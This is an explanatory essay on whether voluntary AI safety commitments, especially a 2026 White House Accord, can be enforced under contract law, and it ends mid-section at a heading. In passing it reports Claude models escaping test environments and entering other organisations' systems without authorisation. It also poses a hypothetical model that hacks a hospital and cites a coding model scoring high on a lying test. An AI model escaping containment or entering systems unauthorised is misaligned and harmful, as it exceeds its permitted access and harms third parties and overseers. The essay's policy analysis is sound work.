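# Who can enforce voluntary AI safety commitments made to several parties

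## What AI companies have pledged, and to whom

A voluntary AI safety commitment is an AI company's public promise to take a precaution that the law does not require, such as testing a model for dangerous abilities before release or letting outsiders check its safeguards. Companies make some of these promises alone, in policies on their own websites, and others together, usually at a government's invitation. The three most important joint pledges are the White House commitments of 2023, the Frontier AI Safety Commitments of the May 2024 summit in Seoul, and the White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Accord), which President Donald Trump and six technology executives signed on 29 September 2026. All three concern frontier models, the most capable general-purpose systems of their day.

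None of the three has a clause on what happens when a company breaks its pledge. Anyone who wants to enforce a pledge must therefore find a rule elsewhere, such as in contract law, consumer law or a statute. Possible enforcers include a government, an auditor, a customer, a person harmed by the technology, a rival that signed the same document and a public-interest group. Their chances depend a good deal on exactly what the companies wrote and to whom.

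### The White House commitments of 2023

On 21 July 2023 the Biden administration announced voluntary commitments from seven companies: Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. Eight more joined in September (Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI), and Apple followed in 2024.

The list had eight items. The companies would test their models before release, partly with independent experts, and share information about risks with governments and one another. They would protect their model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief could copy and run. They would help outsiders find and report flaws, develop ways for people to recognise AI-generated sound and images, and publish what their systems can and cannot do. They would also research harms to society, such as bias and loss of privacy, and work on large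 problems such as disease and climate change.

The promise to test in the July list covered only generative models more powerful than the industry's current frontier. Read literally, it excludes a new model that merely equals the best ones already on sale. Ee and O'Brien, in *Putting New AI Lab Commitments in Context*, thought this focus on frontier models notable.

It is less clear who received these promises. The administration announced that it had "secured" them, which suggests that it had asked for them and that they were made to it. But the list has no addressee, and its items would benefit different groups. Information-sharing would benefit governments and the other companies, labels on AI-generated images would benefit the people who see them, and published reports are for everyone. The companies meant the commitments to last until regulations covering substantially the same issues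 came into force, but no one specified who would decide when that had happened.

In a 2025 paper, *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Jennifer Wang, Kayla Huang, Kevin Klyman and colleagues scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric based on the eight commitments, using only what each company had made public. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and the average was a little over 50%. On the security of model weights, the average was 17%, and eleven of the sixteen companies scored zero.

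Those figures measure what companies had disclosed as of 2025. A company could protect its weights very well and still score zero if it published nothing about doing so, perhaps for good security reasons. A zero therefore doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, but it does mean that outsiders had no way of telling, which is a serious problem for anyone hoping to enforce the commitment. Wang and colleagues recommended that companies promising future action also disclose, in a form others can verify, how they are carrying it out.

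### The Seoul commitments of 2024

The British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments on 21 May 2024, at the opening of a summit they co-hosted. Sixteen companies initially agreed to them, and the group was far more international than the one in Washington. It included Mistral AI from France, Samsung and Naver from South Korea, G42 from the United Arab Emirates and Zhipu AI from China, as well as Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, OpenAI and Elon Musk's xAI. A few others, including Nvidia, joined later.

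Each company's central promise was to publish a safety framework before the next summit, which France held in February 2025. A safety framework is a company's own document on how it will test its most capable models and respond to the risks it finds. In it, the company had to set thresholds, which are levels of risk it would treat as intolerable unless it could reduce them. If no safeguard could bring a model's risk below the threshold, the company would not develop or deploy that model. This is the strongest promise in the three pledges, although each company sets its own thresholds.

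The companies also pledged to be open about how they were carrying this out, except where disclosure would raise risks or reveal commercial secrets to a degree out of proportion to the benefit to society. They were to share more detail with "trusted actors", including their home governments, "as appropriate". Apart from the deadline for publishing, the text sets no dates, and the commitments have no end date. Under the heading "accountable", the text covers only roles, responsibilities and resources within the company, and it names no outside body to which a company must answer.

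Unlike the 2023 list, the Seoul commitments produced a separate framework of definite statements from each company. Outsiders can compare a framework with what the company later did, and some legislatures have since attached legal duties to such frameworks.

### The Accord of September 2026

The Accord consists of one page of text and one page of signatures. Sundar Pichai signed for Google, Dario Amodei for Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg for Meta, Greg Brockman for OpenAI, Musk for xAI (now part of his rocket company, SpaceX) and Jensen Huang for the chipmaker Nvidia. Trump also signed. Many more executives were at the White House that day, including Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, who did not sign, Hindustan Times reported. Microsoft and Amazon had joined both earlier pledges, so if Microsoft released a frontier model without outside testing, people could cite the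 2023 list against it but not the Accord.

The subtitle is "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities". The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) reproduced most of the wording, which sets out four "layers of controls and audits":

1. Internal controls that monitor a model's capabilities and its alignment (roughly, whether it behaves as its developer intends) during training and deployment. They cover cybersecurity, biosecurity and chemical threats, and they are to ensure that models do not hack or enter technical systems in unintended ways.
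2. An internal team that checks whether the controls work and gets faults repaired.
3. An independent external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work as intended.
4. An independent committee of the board of directors, which receives reports from the people running the controls and from the auditors, and makes sure that someone fixes the problems.

The clause on hacking followed recent incidents during AI testing. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Anthropic had reported four cases in which its Claude models got out of test environments and onto the internet, then entered other organisations' systems without authorisation. OpenAI and Meta had also disclosed testing incidents.

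Eastland (2026), in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures*, pointed out that the four layers are worded with "should". This is advice, and an executive can sincerely agree that every developer should hire an auditor without undertaking to hire one. The closing sentence is firmer. In it, the signatories call the controls and audits critical, whether or not the law requires them, and add that "each of our companies are committed to doing this". "This" refers to the four layers, so the six companies come close to promising to adopt them. The wording is not clearly a promise, because "are committed" can describe an attitude, as when a firm is committed to excellence, as easily as it can create an obligation.

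The companies use their plainest wording for the easiest task, saying they "will meet regularly" to set standards and best practices, as quoted in Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), *AISN #83*, the Center for AI Safety's newsletter. Even this promise carries a legal risk, since competitors who meet to agree on standards may face antitrust claims. *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), a briefing by the law firm Crowell & Moring, noted that plaintiffs had already sued over the companies' alleged coordination to "pace" AI development.

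The third layer covers outside audits of the company's controls, so the auditor need not examine each new model. The audit also need not come before release, whereas the 2023 list put testing before release. The Accord has no common auditor or single testing method, as Business Standard's *US AI accord* observed. The auditor's reports go to a committee of the company's own board, and none of the four layers requires publication, so a signatory could skip the audit for months before anyone outside noticed.

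The commitment also has no end date. The signatories wrote only that "over time" it may make sense to turn the steps into laws or regulations, and their commitment does not depend on whether that happens. The page does not cover breaches.

On the day of the signing, Trump said he would name someone to oversee the agreement and suggested a committee of about ten people to watch over the effort, according to NEPM's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026). On 4 October he announced a "Super Intelligence Force", whose four leaders include the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the main US consumer-protection agency. The tasks that Crowell & Moring describes, coordinating federal policy and writing a report within 120 days, do not include policing the Accord.

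The pledges gained deadlines on 3 December, when officials from the administration's AI task force met the six companies. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the White House announced that the companies had agreed to form an internal team and hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum standards for their internal controls. They also "will aim", a weaker commitment, to have a board committee meet by then to review compliance. TNOnline's *EUA* (2026) added that the signatories will coordinate through the Frontier Model Forum, the industry's own association. The deadline for hiring an auditor makes a failure much easier to spot, but it comes from the government's summary of a meeting, and the signed page has no such date.

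### How people received the Accord

Trump told reporters that the Accord was "morally binding" and "almost like a constitution", and he praised the companies for "tremendous self-policing". Eastland said the document carries no legal weight. That is the common view in the press, and it is probably right about the Accord taken alone, but it leaves open whether some other body of law attaches consequences to a promise that six companies made so publicly.

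*Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) reports that Amodei called the Accord only "a start", while David Sacks, who advises Trump on AI, declared that the companies were "accepting responsibility" for safety. Zuckerberg wrote on X that the leaders of every major American lab "have committed to implementing" the controls and several layers of audits, leaving out the Accord's "should". A customer who read only his post would expect a firmer promise than the Accord makes.

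Critics focused on the Accord's lack of enforcement. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the University of Southern California, questioned relying so heavily on self-policing. Alex Pascal of the Berkman Klein Center for Internet and Society told reporters that only legal liability, regulation and a change in the race between developers would reduce the risks. Hiscott and Hendrycks judged that the Accord adds little to what the companies had already promised. They have a point on substance, since most signatories had accepted outside testing in 2023 and all six had joined the Seoul commitments. But the Accord does add a sitting president's signature alongside those of the companies' leaders, and a single text that they all signed at the same time.

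### Whom the companies might owe it to

The Accord does not specify to whom the companies make their promise. Its text and the ceremony suggest four candidates.

The first possible recipient of the pledges is the president, or through him the United States. Trump signed, and told reporters that he "signed it as president". His officials now meet the companies to set dates, much as a party expecting performance would. But the four layers, the regular meetings and the closing commitment are all things for the companies to do. The government promises nothing in return, and Trump himself said the companies have to police themselves.

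The signatories may also have made the commitments to one another. The word "joint" appears in the subtitle and "our companies" in the closing sentence, and the promise to meet regularly makes little sense unless the six made it to one another. Each company also has a commercial interest in the others' compliance, because audits take time and money and a company that skips them can release its model sooner. Yet no company made its own commitment conditional on what the others do.

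The text names customers and the public twice. The opening sentence mentions building trust with them, and according to a later sentence, quoted in IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign 'super intelligence' accord*, the four steps give "each company, its customers, and the public" confidence in the technology. This is good evidence that the signatories had these people in mind, but weaker evidence that they were promising them anything, since a company can hope to reassure people without owing them a duty. The list of those who gain confidence also starts with the companies themselves.

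### The legal terms

Lawyers have standard names for these positions. If Ann pays a builder to mend her mother's roof, the builder is the promisor because he makes the promise, and Ann is the promisee because he makes it to her. Her mother received no promise, but she is a beneficiary because she gains if the builder keeps his. Since Ann and the builder meant the work for her, she may be an intended beneficiary, a person to whom the parties meant to give a right to have the promise kept. A neighbour whose view improves is an incidental beneficiary, who gains from the work but has no right to insist on it.

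Suppose the builder never turns up. To sue him, a person needs a right of action, a legal rule that lets that kind of person bring that kind of claim. Contract law gives one to Ann and may give one to her mother, but it gives none to the neighbour, even if he disliked the old roof. Statutes can also create rights of action, and some give them only to a government agency. Action by a government body is public enforcement, and action by anyone else is private enforcement.

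A claimant in a US federal court also needs standing, meaning a personal stake in the case. The usual test has three parts: the claimant has suffered or is about to suffer a real and specific injury, the defendant's conduct caused it, and a court ruling could put it right. Anger at a broken promise does not normally count as an injury. A claimant can have standing without a right of action. If someone breaks a contract to mend a roof, and rain runs off it and floods the neighbour's cellar, the neighbour has an injury but cannot sue for breach of a contract that had nothing to do with him, though he may have some other claim. State and foreign courts have their own rules on standing and rights of action.

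The last element is the remedy, which is what the court can order if the claimant wins. Damages are money to make up for a loss. An injunction is an order to do something or to stop doing it. A civil penalty is a sum that the wrongdoer pays, usually to the government, whether or not anybody lost money. Whether a promise is enforceable therefore depends on who has a right of action, whether that person has standing and what remedy is available, and a claim can fail on any of the three.

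### A missed audit

An invented case can test these ideas on the Accord. A signatory trains a frontier model and releases it in the spring of 2027. The company had pledged an independent assessment of the model's controls, but no auditor or evaluator has done one, and the deadline for hiring an auditor has passed. The company never announced that it was leaving the Accord. Its customers pay for the model under ordinary terms of service. A second signatory paid for its own audit, which delayed the launch of its competing model. Then a former employee tells a newspaper what happened.

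In the first version of the case, the company breaks its pledge but nothing else goes wrong. Many people might say that the company made the pledge to them, but hardly any of them has lost anything a court could measure. The customers got a working product, though perhaps a less trustworthy one than they thought they were buying. The second signatory may have lost some sales.

In the second version, the model goes on to break into a hospital's computers, and the hospital has to shut its systems down and pay to restore them. The hospital has clearly been harmed, but it never dealt with the company and took no part in the Accord, except as a member of the public. The company has arguably now failed on two of the four layers, since the first was supposed to ensure that models do not hack. If the hospital based its case on the missing audit, it could also struggle to show that the lack of an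 audit caused the harm, because an auditor might have looked at the controls and passed them.

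## When a public pledge becomes a contract

The customers and the second signatory in the missed-audit example would be in a much stronger position if the Accord were a contract. The *Restatement (Second) of Contracts*, a summary of American contract law that courts often follow, defines a contract as a promise for which the law gives a remedy if it is broken (Open Casebook, *Contracts*). That definition doesn't help much on its own, so courts look for an offer, an acceptance, something given by each side in exchange (called consideration), and terms definite enough to apply. English courts also ask whether the parties intended to be legally bound, and American courts sometimes do.

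The Accord does better on some of these than its critics suggest. It is weakest on the more basic question of whether the companies promised to do anything.

### Offer and acceptance

In 1891 a London company advertised the carbolic smoke ball, a rubber ball that puffed carbolic acid up the user's nose and supposedly prevented influenza. The company offered £100 to anyone who caught influenza after using the ball three times a day for two weeks, and said it had deposited £1,000 in a bank to show its sincerity. Louisa Carlill bought one, used it for nearly two months and caught influenza. The company refused to pay, arguing among other things that nobody can make a contract with the whole world.

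Carlill won *Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Company* in the Court of Appeal in 1892. Lord Justice Bowen explained that the company had made an offer to the whole world but a contract only with the people who took it up. Carlill accepted by using the ball as directed, without having to write to the company first. Lord Justice Lindley thought the bank deposit showed that the company was doing more than boasting. So companies facing a claim on the Accord could not defend themselves by arguing that they addressed it to nobody in particular.

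An American case a century later went the other way. PepsiCo ran a promotion that let customers exchange points for merchandise. Its television commercial ended with a teenager landing a Harrier fighter jet at his school and a caption pricing the jet at 7,000,000 points. John Leonard noticed he could buy points for ten cents each. He raised about $700,000 and sent PepsiCo a cheque, fifteen points and an order form on which he had written "1 Harrier Jet". PepsiCo's agents returned the cheque with some coupons, and the dispute went to court.

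In 1999, Judge Kimba Wood rejected Leonard's claim to the jet in PepsiCo's commercial (opinion reprinted in Mark, 2024, *Contracts Class Simulation*). An advertisement usually only invites people to negotiate. It can be an offer if it is "clear, definite, and explicit" and leaves nothing to settle, as when a Minneapolis store advertised three fur coats at $1 each, first come, first served. PepsiCo's commercial did not meet this exception because it left the details to a catalogue, which did not include the jet. Wood also found that no reasonable person would have taken the offer of a jet seriously. The test was what a reasonable person would have understood, regardless of what Leonard or PepsiCo privately thought. The Second Circuit affirmed her decision in a few paragraphs in *Leonard v. PepsiCo, Inc* (2000).

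Wood distinguished *Carlill* because the smoke ball company had offered a reward for doing a particular thing. She cited other reward cases, including one about a promise made in front of officials. At a hearing of the Washington State Gambling Commission, an executive whose firm distributed punchboards, a kind of gambling game, said he would pay $100,000 to anyone who found a crooked one. A former bartender found two. The executive confirmed that he was serious but then refused to pay, and the court enforced the promise.

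An executive's public statement at a government event can therefore create a contract with a stranger. But the stranger must be able to accept the offer by doing something, and the Accord doesn't ask the public to do anything. The smoke ball company asked people to use its product in a set way and said what they would get if they did. The Accord's signatories wanted the public to have confidence in them, but having confidence is not an act that can accept an offer. A company could easily write a pledge that worked like the smoke ball advertisement by offering a million dollars to the first person to show that the company had released a frontier model without an outside audit. The former employee in the missed-audit example could then try to collect.

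Offer and acceptance are much easier to find among the six companies. Their leaders signed the same page at the same event, and signing is the ordinary way to accept written terms. The signatures also remove an obstacle Leonard faced, since New York law requires a signed document for some kinds of contract and he had none.

### Something in exchange

Courts generally do not enforce a promise to make a gift, because the recipient has given nothing in return. The smoke ball company argued that Carlill had given it nothing. Lindley replied that people who used the ball would spread confidence in it and so increase sales, and that Carlill had accepted the inconvenience of using it three times a day for two weeks at the company's request.

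AI companies also gain when customers trust them. But the signatories asked customers for nothing in return for the audits, so a customer would struggle to use Lindley's reasoning, particularly in an American court. As Davis explains in *Contracts in United States Common Law*, a contract there normally requires a bargain, in which both sides agree to an exchange.

The best argument for a contract is that the companies made a bargain with one another. Two promises can be consideration for each other, so no payment is needed. On this view, Google promised to hire an outside auditor partly to get the same promise from Meta, OpenAI and the rest, and they made their promises for the same reason.

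There is some evidence that the companies think this way. In February 2026 Anthropic weakened its safety policy, and its chief scientist, Jared Kaplan, told TIME that the company could not make unilateral commitments while competitors were "blazing ahead" (Gallagher, *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*). A company in that position has a good reason to make promises in exchange for promises from its rivals.

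However, the companies' commitments are not conditional on one another, and according to AI Central's *Incumbent Advantage*, a sceptical commentary on the Accord, every signatory already operates all four layers. If so, it is harder to believe that any of them promised audits to obtain the others' promises. There could still be consideration, because a company that promises to keep doing something gives up its freedom to stop. Six rivals signing one page called a "Joint Commitment" also looks much like an exchange, and consideration is probably the strongest element of one signatory's claim against another.

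But the exchange works only if each company promised something. A builder who says he will mend a roof if he feels like it has promised nothing, and a court won't treat his words as consideration. A company defending itself in the missed-audit example would therefore start by pointing to the word "should". In Homeland Security News Wire's *Trump's AI Safety Pact Is Toothless. But There Is a Path Forward*, a former negotiator of security agreements between the US government and foreign investors wrote that any government lawyer would replace "believe" and "should" with "will" or "shall". The negotiator's reason was that nobody can ever show that a statement using the weaker words was false.

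The verb in a public pledge can strongly affect whether the pledge becomes a contract. New Zealand's education ministry once stated that people who completed a teaching course "will be appointed" to jobs for two years. When it withdrew the guarantee, a graduate sued, and the country's Court of Appeal decided in 1994 that those words created a contract.

A claimant could reply that the Accord's closing sentence, in which the companies "are committed to doing this", turns the "should" of the four layers into a promise. Republic World's *'Morally Binding' But Voluntary* reported that the document "mandates" the four layers for each company, while the former negotiator thought that it did not compel the companies to do anything. The test is what a reasonable person would understand, so this disagreement gives the claimant some support. But the negotiator's reading seems better, because the only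 "will" in the text concerns meetings.

### Intention to be legally bound

English law has treated the intention to be legally bound as a separate requirement for a contract since 1919, when the Court of Appeal refused to enforce a husband's promise to pay his wife £30 a month while they lived apart. Courts presume that family members do not intend their arrangements to be legally binding, and that businesses do. Businesses can rebut this presumption by stating otherwise in writing. In one well-known case, firms had stated that their document was not a legal agreement, and the court held that it was not binding.

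The American rule looks like the reverse. Under section 21 of the Restatement, reproduced in Open Casebook's *Formation*, a contract doesn't require anyone to intend a promise to be legally binding, but a stated intention that the promise should have no legal effect may prevent a contract. Klass (2009) points out in *Intent to Contract* that American courts make exceptions for some kinds of promise, including preliminary agreements and promises made for nothing in return, where the parties' intention to be bound can matter. The Accord could fall into either group, since the companies still have to meet and settle the standards.

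The parts of the Accord that the press has reproduced contain no disclaimer like the two firms'. The closest thing is Trump's remark to reporters that the Accord was "morally binding", which suggests that it was not legally binding. However, Trump does not speak for the companies. A court could treat his remark as evidence of what everyone present understood, but it is not a term they agreed to.

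The companies would also argue that the Accord is voluntary, as House Speaker Mike Johnson described it, but this argument is weaker than it sounds. Nearly every contract is voluntary in the sense that nobody had to sign it, and people who choose to take out a mortgage still have to repay it. Calling the Accord voluntary helps a company only if it means that signatories may stop complying whenever they like, and none of the quoted wording allows that.

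The form of the document is better evidence for the companies. Lowenstein (2018), in *It's a Deal*, lists what American courts consider when they work out what the parties meant, including the type of agreement, how complete and specific its terms are, and the relationship between the parties. The Accord is 308 words long, and executives signed it at a political event. These companies employ many lawyers, and if they had wanted a contract about safety audits, they would have written a much longer document.

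### Terms a court can apply

To enforce an agreement, a judge must be able to tell whether someone broke it and what remedy to order. LexisNexis' *Drafting Advice Avoiding Accidental Contracting* frames the question as whether the parties settled the essential terms clearly enough for a court to enforce them.

According to a legal commentary on Mondaq, a website that carries articles by law firms, the Accord does not set qualifications for auditors, define independence or specify what auditors must report. If a signatory hired its former head of safety to spend an afternoon reviewing its controls, a judge would have little basis for deciding whether that counted as an independent audit.

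The missed-audit example is easier because the company hired nobody. In the smoke ball case, the company argued that its advertisement was too vague because it gave no date by which a user had to catch influenza. Lindley preferred to read the advertisement as covering a reasonable time after using the ball, while Bowen preferred to read it as covering only the period of use. They did not need to agree, because Carlill caught influenza while still using the ball. Similarly, a company that hired no auditor has missed its audit however "auditor" is defined.

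The company would then argue that the Accord has no deadline, so it could still hire an auditor. Courts often fill this gap by requiring performance within a reasonable time, as Lindley did. The dates the White House announced in December would help a claimant, since they suggest that the companies thought the end of 2026 was a reasonable deadline for hiring an auditor. They are less helpful for determining when the auditor must finish an assessment.

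The absence of a penalty matters less than press coverage suggests. Most everyday contracts don't specify what happens after a breach, and courts award damages anyway. In the first version of the example, however, there is hardly any loss for damages to cover. A court could in theory order the company to hire an auditor, but judges are reluctant to supervise this kind of work, and here they would first have to decide what work the pledge required.

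An American court would probably find that the six companies had no contract about audits, mainly because they wrote "should" and left so much open. A claim that they had agreed to meet regularly would be a little stronger but almost worthless, since a missed meeting is unlikely to lose anyone money. It would also run into antitrust limits on what rivals may agree to.

### Whether the United States is a party

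The government promised nothing in the text of the Accord, so Trump's signature makes it at most a promisee. To enforce the companies' promises as a contract, the government would need to have given them something else in return.

The government might have offered the companies light regulation in an unspoken trade for audits. Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that the administration has repeatedly rejected calls for sweeping federal legislation and prefers self-policing. But the Accord leaves room for later laws, so nobody gave up the power to legislate. The companies also got little restraint in practice, since the Federal Trade Commission disclosed an investigation of OpenAI, Anthropic and other AI companies on 30 September, the day after the signing.

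An official can bind the United States to a contract only within the powers that the Constitution or a statute gives. The Supreme Court held in *Federal Crop Insurance Corp. v. Merrill* (1947) that people who deal with the government bear the risk that an official has exceeded that authority. This would be a more serious obstacle for a company trying to enforce a commitment against the government than for the government trying to enforce one against a company.

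The government has experience making enforceable agreements with companies. The former negotiator worked for the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States, which reviews foreign investments for national security risks. Congress gave the committee power to make agreements that reduce those risks, and the law requires the agreements to be effective, verifiable, and capable of being monitored and enforced. The Accord has neither a statute like this nor an executive order behind it. Trump's signature reads more naturally as a sponsor's endorsement than as a contracting party's signature.

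### Relying on a pledge

American courts can sometimes enforce a promise even if the promisor received nothing in return. The usual statement of this doctrine, called promissory estoppel, is section 90 of the Restatement. The promisor must have had reason to expect that someone would act on the promise, and someone must have done so. The court must also conclude that enforcement is the only way to avoid injustice, and it may limit the remedy, for example to the money the person lost by relying on the promise.

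In *Feinberg v. Pfeiffer Co.* (1959), a Missouri company promised a long-serving employee $200 a month for life, starting whenever she chose to retire. She retired, and some years later the company cut the payments. She had given nothing new in exchange for the pension, but she had left a paid job because of it, and the court made the company pay.

Promissory estoppel requires a promise, so the word "should" remains a problem. But the doctrine does not require a bargain, which makes it more useful to outsiders. The Accord's line about customer and public confidence is also good evidence that the companies expected people to act on it, since confident customers are less likely to do their own checks.

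The second signatory in the example has the strongest case because it paid for an audit and launched late. To win, it would have to prove that it did both because of the rival's promise. If it had been commissioning outside evaluations for years, as AI Central maintains every frontier lab does, it would struggle to show that the Accord changed its behavior.

A large customer could also have a claim. Suppose a bank had planned to pay for its own security tests of the model but cancelled them after its managers read the Accord. The bank could point to a particular decision and perhaps to a cost. An ordinary subscriber who had never heard of the Accord did not rely on it. The hospital in the second version didn't either, unless it had put off improving its own defences because it believed that AI companies had their models under control, and its minutes are unlikely to record that reason.

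The companies would reply that it was unreasonable to rely on a document that the president had called only morally binding and that news reports described as voluntary. This argument is strong against a bank with a legal department, but weaker against someone who relied on a single company's statement about itself, such as Zuckerberg's more firmly worded post about the Accord. Claimants in England face a further difficulty because promissory estoppel there can generally be used only to defend against a claim, not to bring one.

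### Why a company may rewrite its own framework

A company writes its safety framework alone, so there is usually no other party who has agreed to it or given anything in return. Even if a court treated the framework as an offer to the public, the company could withdraw that offer by publicly revising the framework. In Carlill v Carbolic Smoke Ball Co, Bowen LJ described the company as liable to anyone who met the condition before it withdrew the offer. Someone who had already relied on the earlier version of a framework might keep a claim for their losses, but they could not stop the change. If the company has written the framework into a contract with a customer, however, it normally cannot change those terms without the customer's agreement.

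Companies have often used this freedom. In April 2025 OpenAI revised its Preparedness Framework, which governs its testing for severe risks, and reserved the right to adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It committed to announcing any such adjustment publicly. Some revisions add precautions. In September 2025 Google added a category to its Frontier Safety Framework for models that could manipulate people in harmful ways.

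The most important change came in February 2026, when version 3.0 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's commitment to pause development if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Kaplan attributed this to competition. Holden Karnofsky, who helped design the original policy, said another reason was that the old version created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", since admitting to them could mean a very expensive slowdown. Gallagher reports that Karnofsky did not think this pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable judgements.

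Karnofsky makes a serious point that a company that must stop when its own tests come out badly has a reason to design gentle tests. But that is also a reason to have someone else do the testing, and it doesn't show that the promise to pause was a mistake. In July 2024, Dominik Hermle and Anton Leicht predicted that companies would discard such policies once they became inconvenient.

Companies can also avoid a commitment by the way they interpret it. Gallagher, who writes for the Midas Project, a group that campaigns on AI companies' conduct, collected several examples:

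- **xAI** published a full framework in August 2025, six months after its deadline under the Seoul commitments. It ruled out releasing any model that lied more than 50% of the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9%, and explained that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.
- **OpenAI** classified GPT-5.3-Codex as high-risk in cybersecurity in February 2026, which under its framework appeared to require safeguards against misalignment. OpenAI said that the wording was ambiguous and that it had meant the safeguards only for models that could also act on their own over long periods. Two outside critics, Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, read the text and found no ambiguity.
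- **Google** released an updated version of Gemini 3's Deep Think mode in the same month. Its score on a reasoning test was 84.6%, against 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro, and the framework called for new evaluations after a material increase in performance. Google first said that the evaluations of the earlier model covered it, and later that it had done additional ones.

The Midas Project is a critic of these companies, and each company had an explanation, but in all three cases the company that wrote the rule also decided what it meant. Under a contract, the other party could have taken the disagreement to a judge.

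Anthropic had also joined the Seoul commitments. Its revision did not change them, and they still include the promise about thresholds. But to treat the Seoul text as a contract, a government would have to show what it had given Anthropic in return.

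## Who may sue when a promise is made to several parties together

If a court overlooks the word "should" and treats the Accord as a binding contract, the company in the missed-audit example has broken a promise to the other five signatories. Can one of the five sue alone, or must the others join? Must it share any money it wins? Can it forgive the breach on behalf of all five?

These questions matter because the five would rarely all want to sue. Nvidia sells chips to other signatories and might not want to sue a large customer. A company considering skipping its own audit would be even less willing.

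### Two meanings of "joint"

The word "joint", which appears in the Accord's subtitle, has two uses in contract law. People can make a promise jointly, which raises the question of whether each must answer for the others, or receive one jointly, which raises the question of who may enforce it.

If two friends borrow $10,000 from a bank together, each of them normally owes the bank the whole $10,000. The court in *Scott v. Kay* quoted a standard American statement of this rule, under which everyone who joins in a promise owes all of it. English and German law start from the same presumption, according to *Solidary Obligations* (2012), an entry in the Max-EuP encyclopedia of European private law. If the rule applied to the Accord's audits, OpenAI would be in breach whenever Meta skipped one.

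But the rule covers only people who promise the same thing, and it can be hard to tell whether they have. *Position Paper on Plurality of Obligors and/or Obligees* (Fontaine 2007) discusses an orchestra whose members each agree to record a symphony. Each player may have promised only to play her own part, in which case only the cellist has to pay if she stays at home. Or the recording company may have made all the players answer for one another. The flautist would then owe damages for the cellist's absence, but could not be required to play the cello.

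In the Accord, each company seems to have promised only its own part. The opening, as Republic World reproduced it, makes every company responsible for "developing its own technology safely", and the closing sentence commits "each of our companies". Google therefore promised audits of its own controls and is not liable for Meta's. The promise to meet regularly is closer to a shared performance, because no company can hold a meeting alone.

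### The American rules

Sections 297 to 301 of the *Restatement (Second) of Contracts* deal with people who receive a promise together. A court first looks at what the parties intended. If a baker promises a cake to each of two brothers, each brother has a right to his own cake. If the baker promises one wedding cake to a couple, they have rights to the same performance.

Parties promised the same performance hold a single joint right to it by default. If each instead held a separate right, called a several right, it could sue alone for its own loss. An audit seems to be the same performance for every company, because Google can't hire an auditor for Anthropic's benefit and leave out Nvidia. So the starting point for the Accord is a joint right held by the five companies that received the promise.

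A company accused of breaking a promise can slow the case down by objecting under section 298 that some holders of the joint right are missing. The court will then refuse to give judgment until all the surviving holders are in the case. The rule used to be stricter. In *Farni v. Tesson* (1861), the U.S. Supreme Court required every living holder to be a plaintiff. Clark's *Joint Promisees*, in a handbook for lawyers, explained that even if one holder disclaimed the right, the others could not sue without it.

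Courts found a way to stop a promisee who doesn't want to sue from blocking the others. According to Samuel Williston's treatise on contracts, reproduced on the website Chest of Books, one promisee could sue in the names of all if it promised to cover the legal costs of anyone who objected. Section 298 keeps this power for money claims. A signatory that wanted a court to order the audit, rather than award money, would have to bring the others into the case, naming the unwilling ones as defendants.

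The rules on payment are riskier for promisees. Under section 299, a promisor who pays one holder of a joint right has paid them all. In a 1984 US Claims Court opinion, Judge Yannello applied this rule to the Hutchens family, who were selling land in Missouri to Richard Brownsberger. The government wanted the right to flood most of the land for a new reservoir. The sellers and the buyer signed an offer to grant that right for $405,000, and the document referred to them together as the "Vendor".

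Brownsberger owned the land by the time the government paid, and the government sent him a cheque for the whole amount. He did not pass the money on to the Hutchenses, who were expecting $405,000 from him as the last part of the price. They won a judgment against him but could not collect it, so they sued the government for paying the wrong person. Yannello dismissed the claim because the Hutchenses had held the right jointly with Brownsberger, so the payment to him counted as payment to them.

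One promisee can also give up the shared right. Page, in *Release By Joint Promisee*, stated the traditional rule that a release by one promisee discharges the debt to all, although a court would set aside a release if that promisee had colluded with the promisor to cheat the others. Similarly, under section 300 of the Restatement, the other promisees can ask a court to forbid a release that would violate a duty to them, or to undo it afterwards as far as needed to protect them. They lose that protection to the extent that the promisor gave something for the release in good faith.

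This protection depends on the promisees owing duties to one another. The Accord has no rule on whether a signatory may release a rival from its promise, so a company that did so openly might violate no duty. If the right is joint, any one of the five could end the dispute for all of them by releasing the rival in a letter.

Section 301 provides that when one holder dies, the right against the promisor passes to the surviving holders, not to the dead person's heirs. Companies don't die as people do, and when two merge, the new company normally takes over the rights of both.

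### When the right is several

The default does not apply if the parties showed a different intention, or if the promisees have distinct interests in the performance or in the remedies for breach. Courts also look at what the promisees gave in return. A joint right is likely if they gave it together, as the Hutchenses and Brownsberger gave rights over one piece of land. Page, in *Rights Of Joint Or Several Promisees*, treated it as a sign of several rights if each promisee gave something of its own.

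Both factors help a signatory that wants to sue alone. If the Accord is a contract, each company gave a promise about its own models in exchange for the others' promises. Their losses would also be distinct. If Anthropic lost some customers because a rival launched early, Nvidia would have no interest in those lost sales.

The subtitle and the single document are evidence of a joint right, but "Joint Commitment" more naturally describes companies making a pledge together than companies sharing one right to sue over it. A court would probably find that each signatory had a several right to damages for its own loss. It might still treat the right to the audit as joint, since section 297 allows the answer to differ by remedy.

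### Absent promisees in federal court

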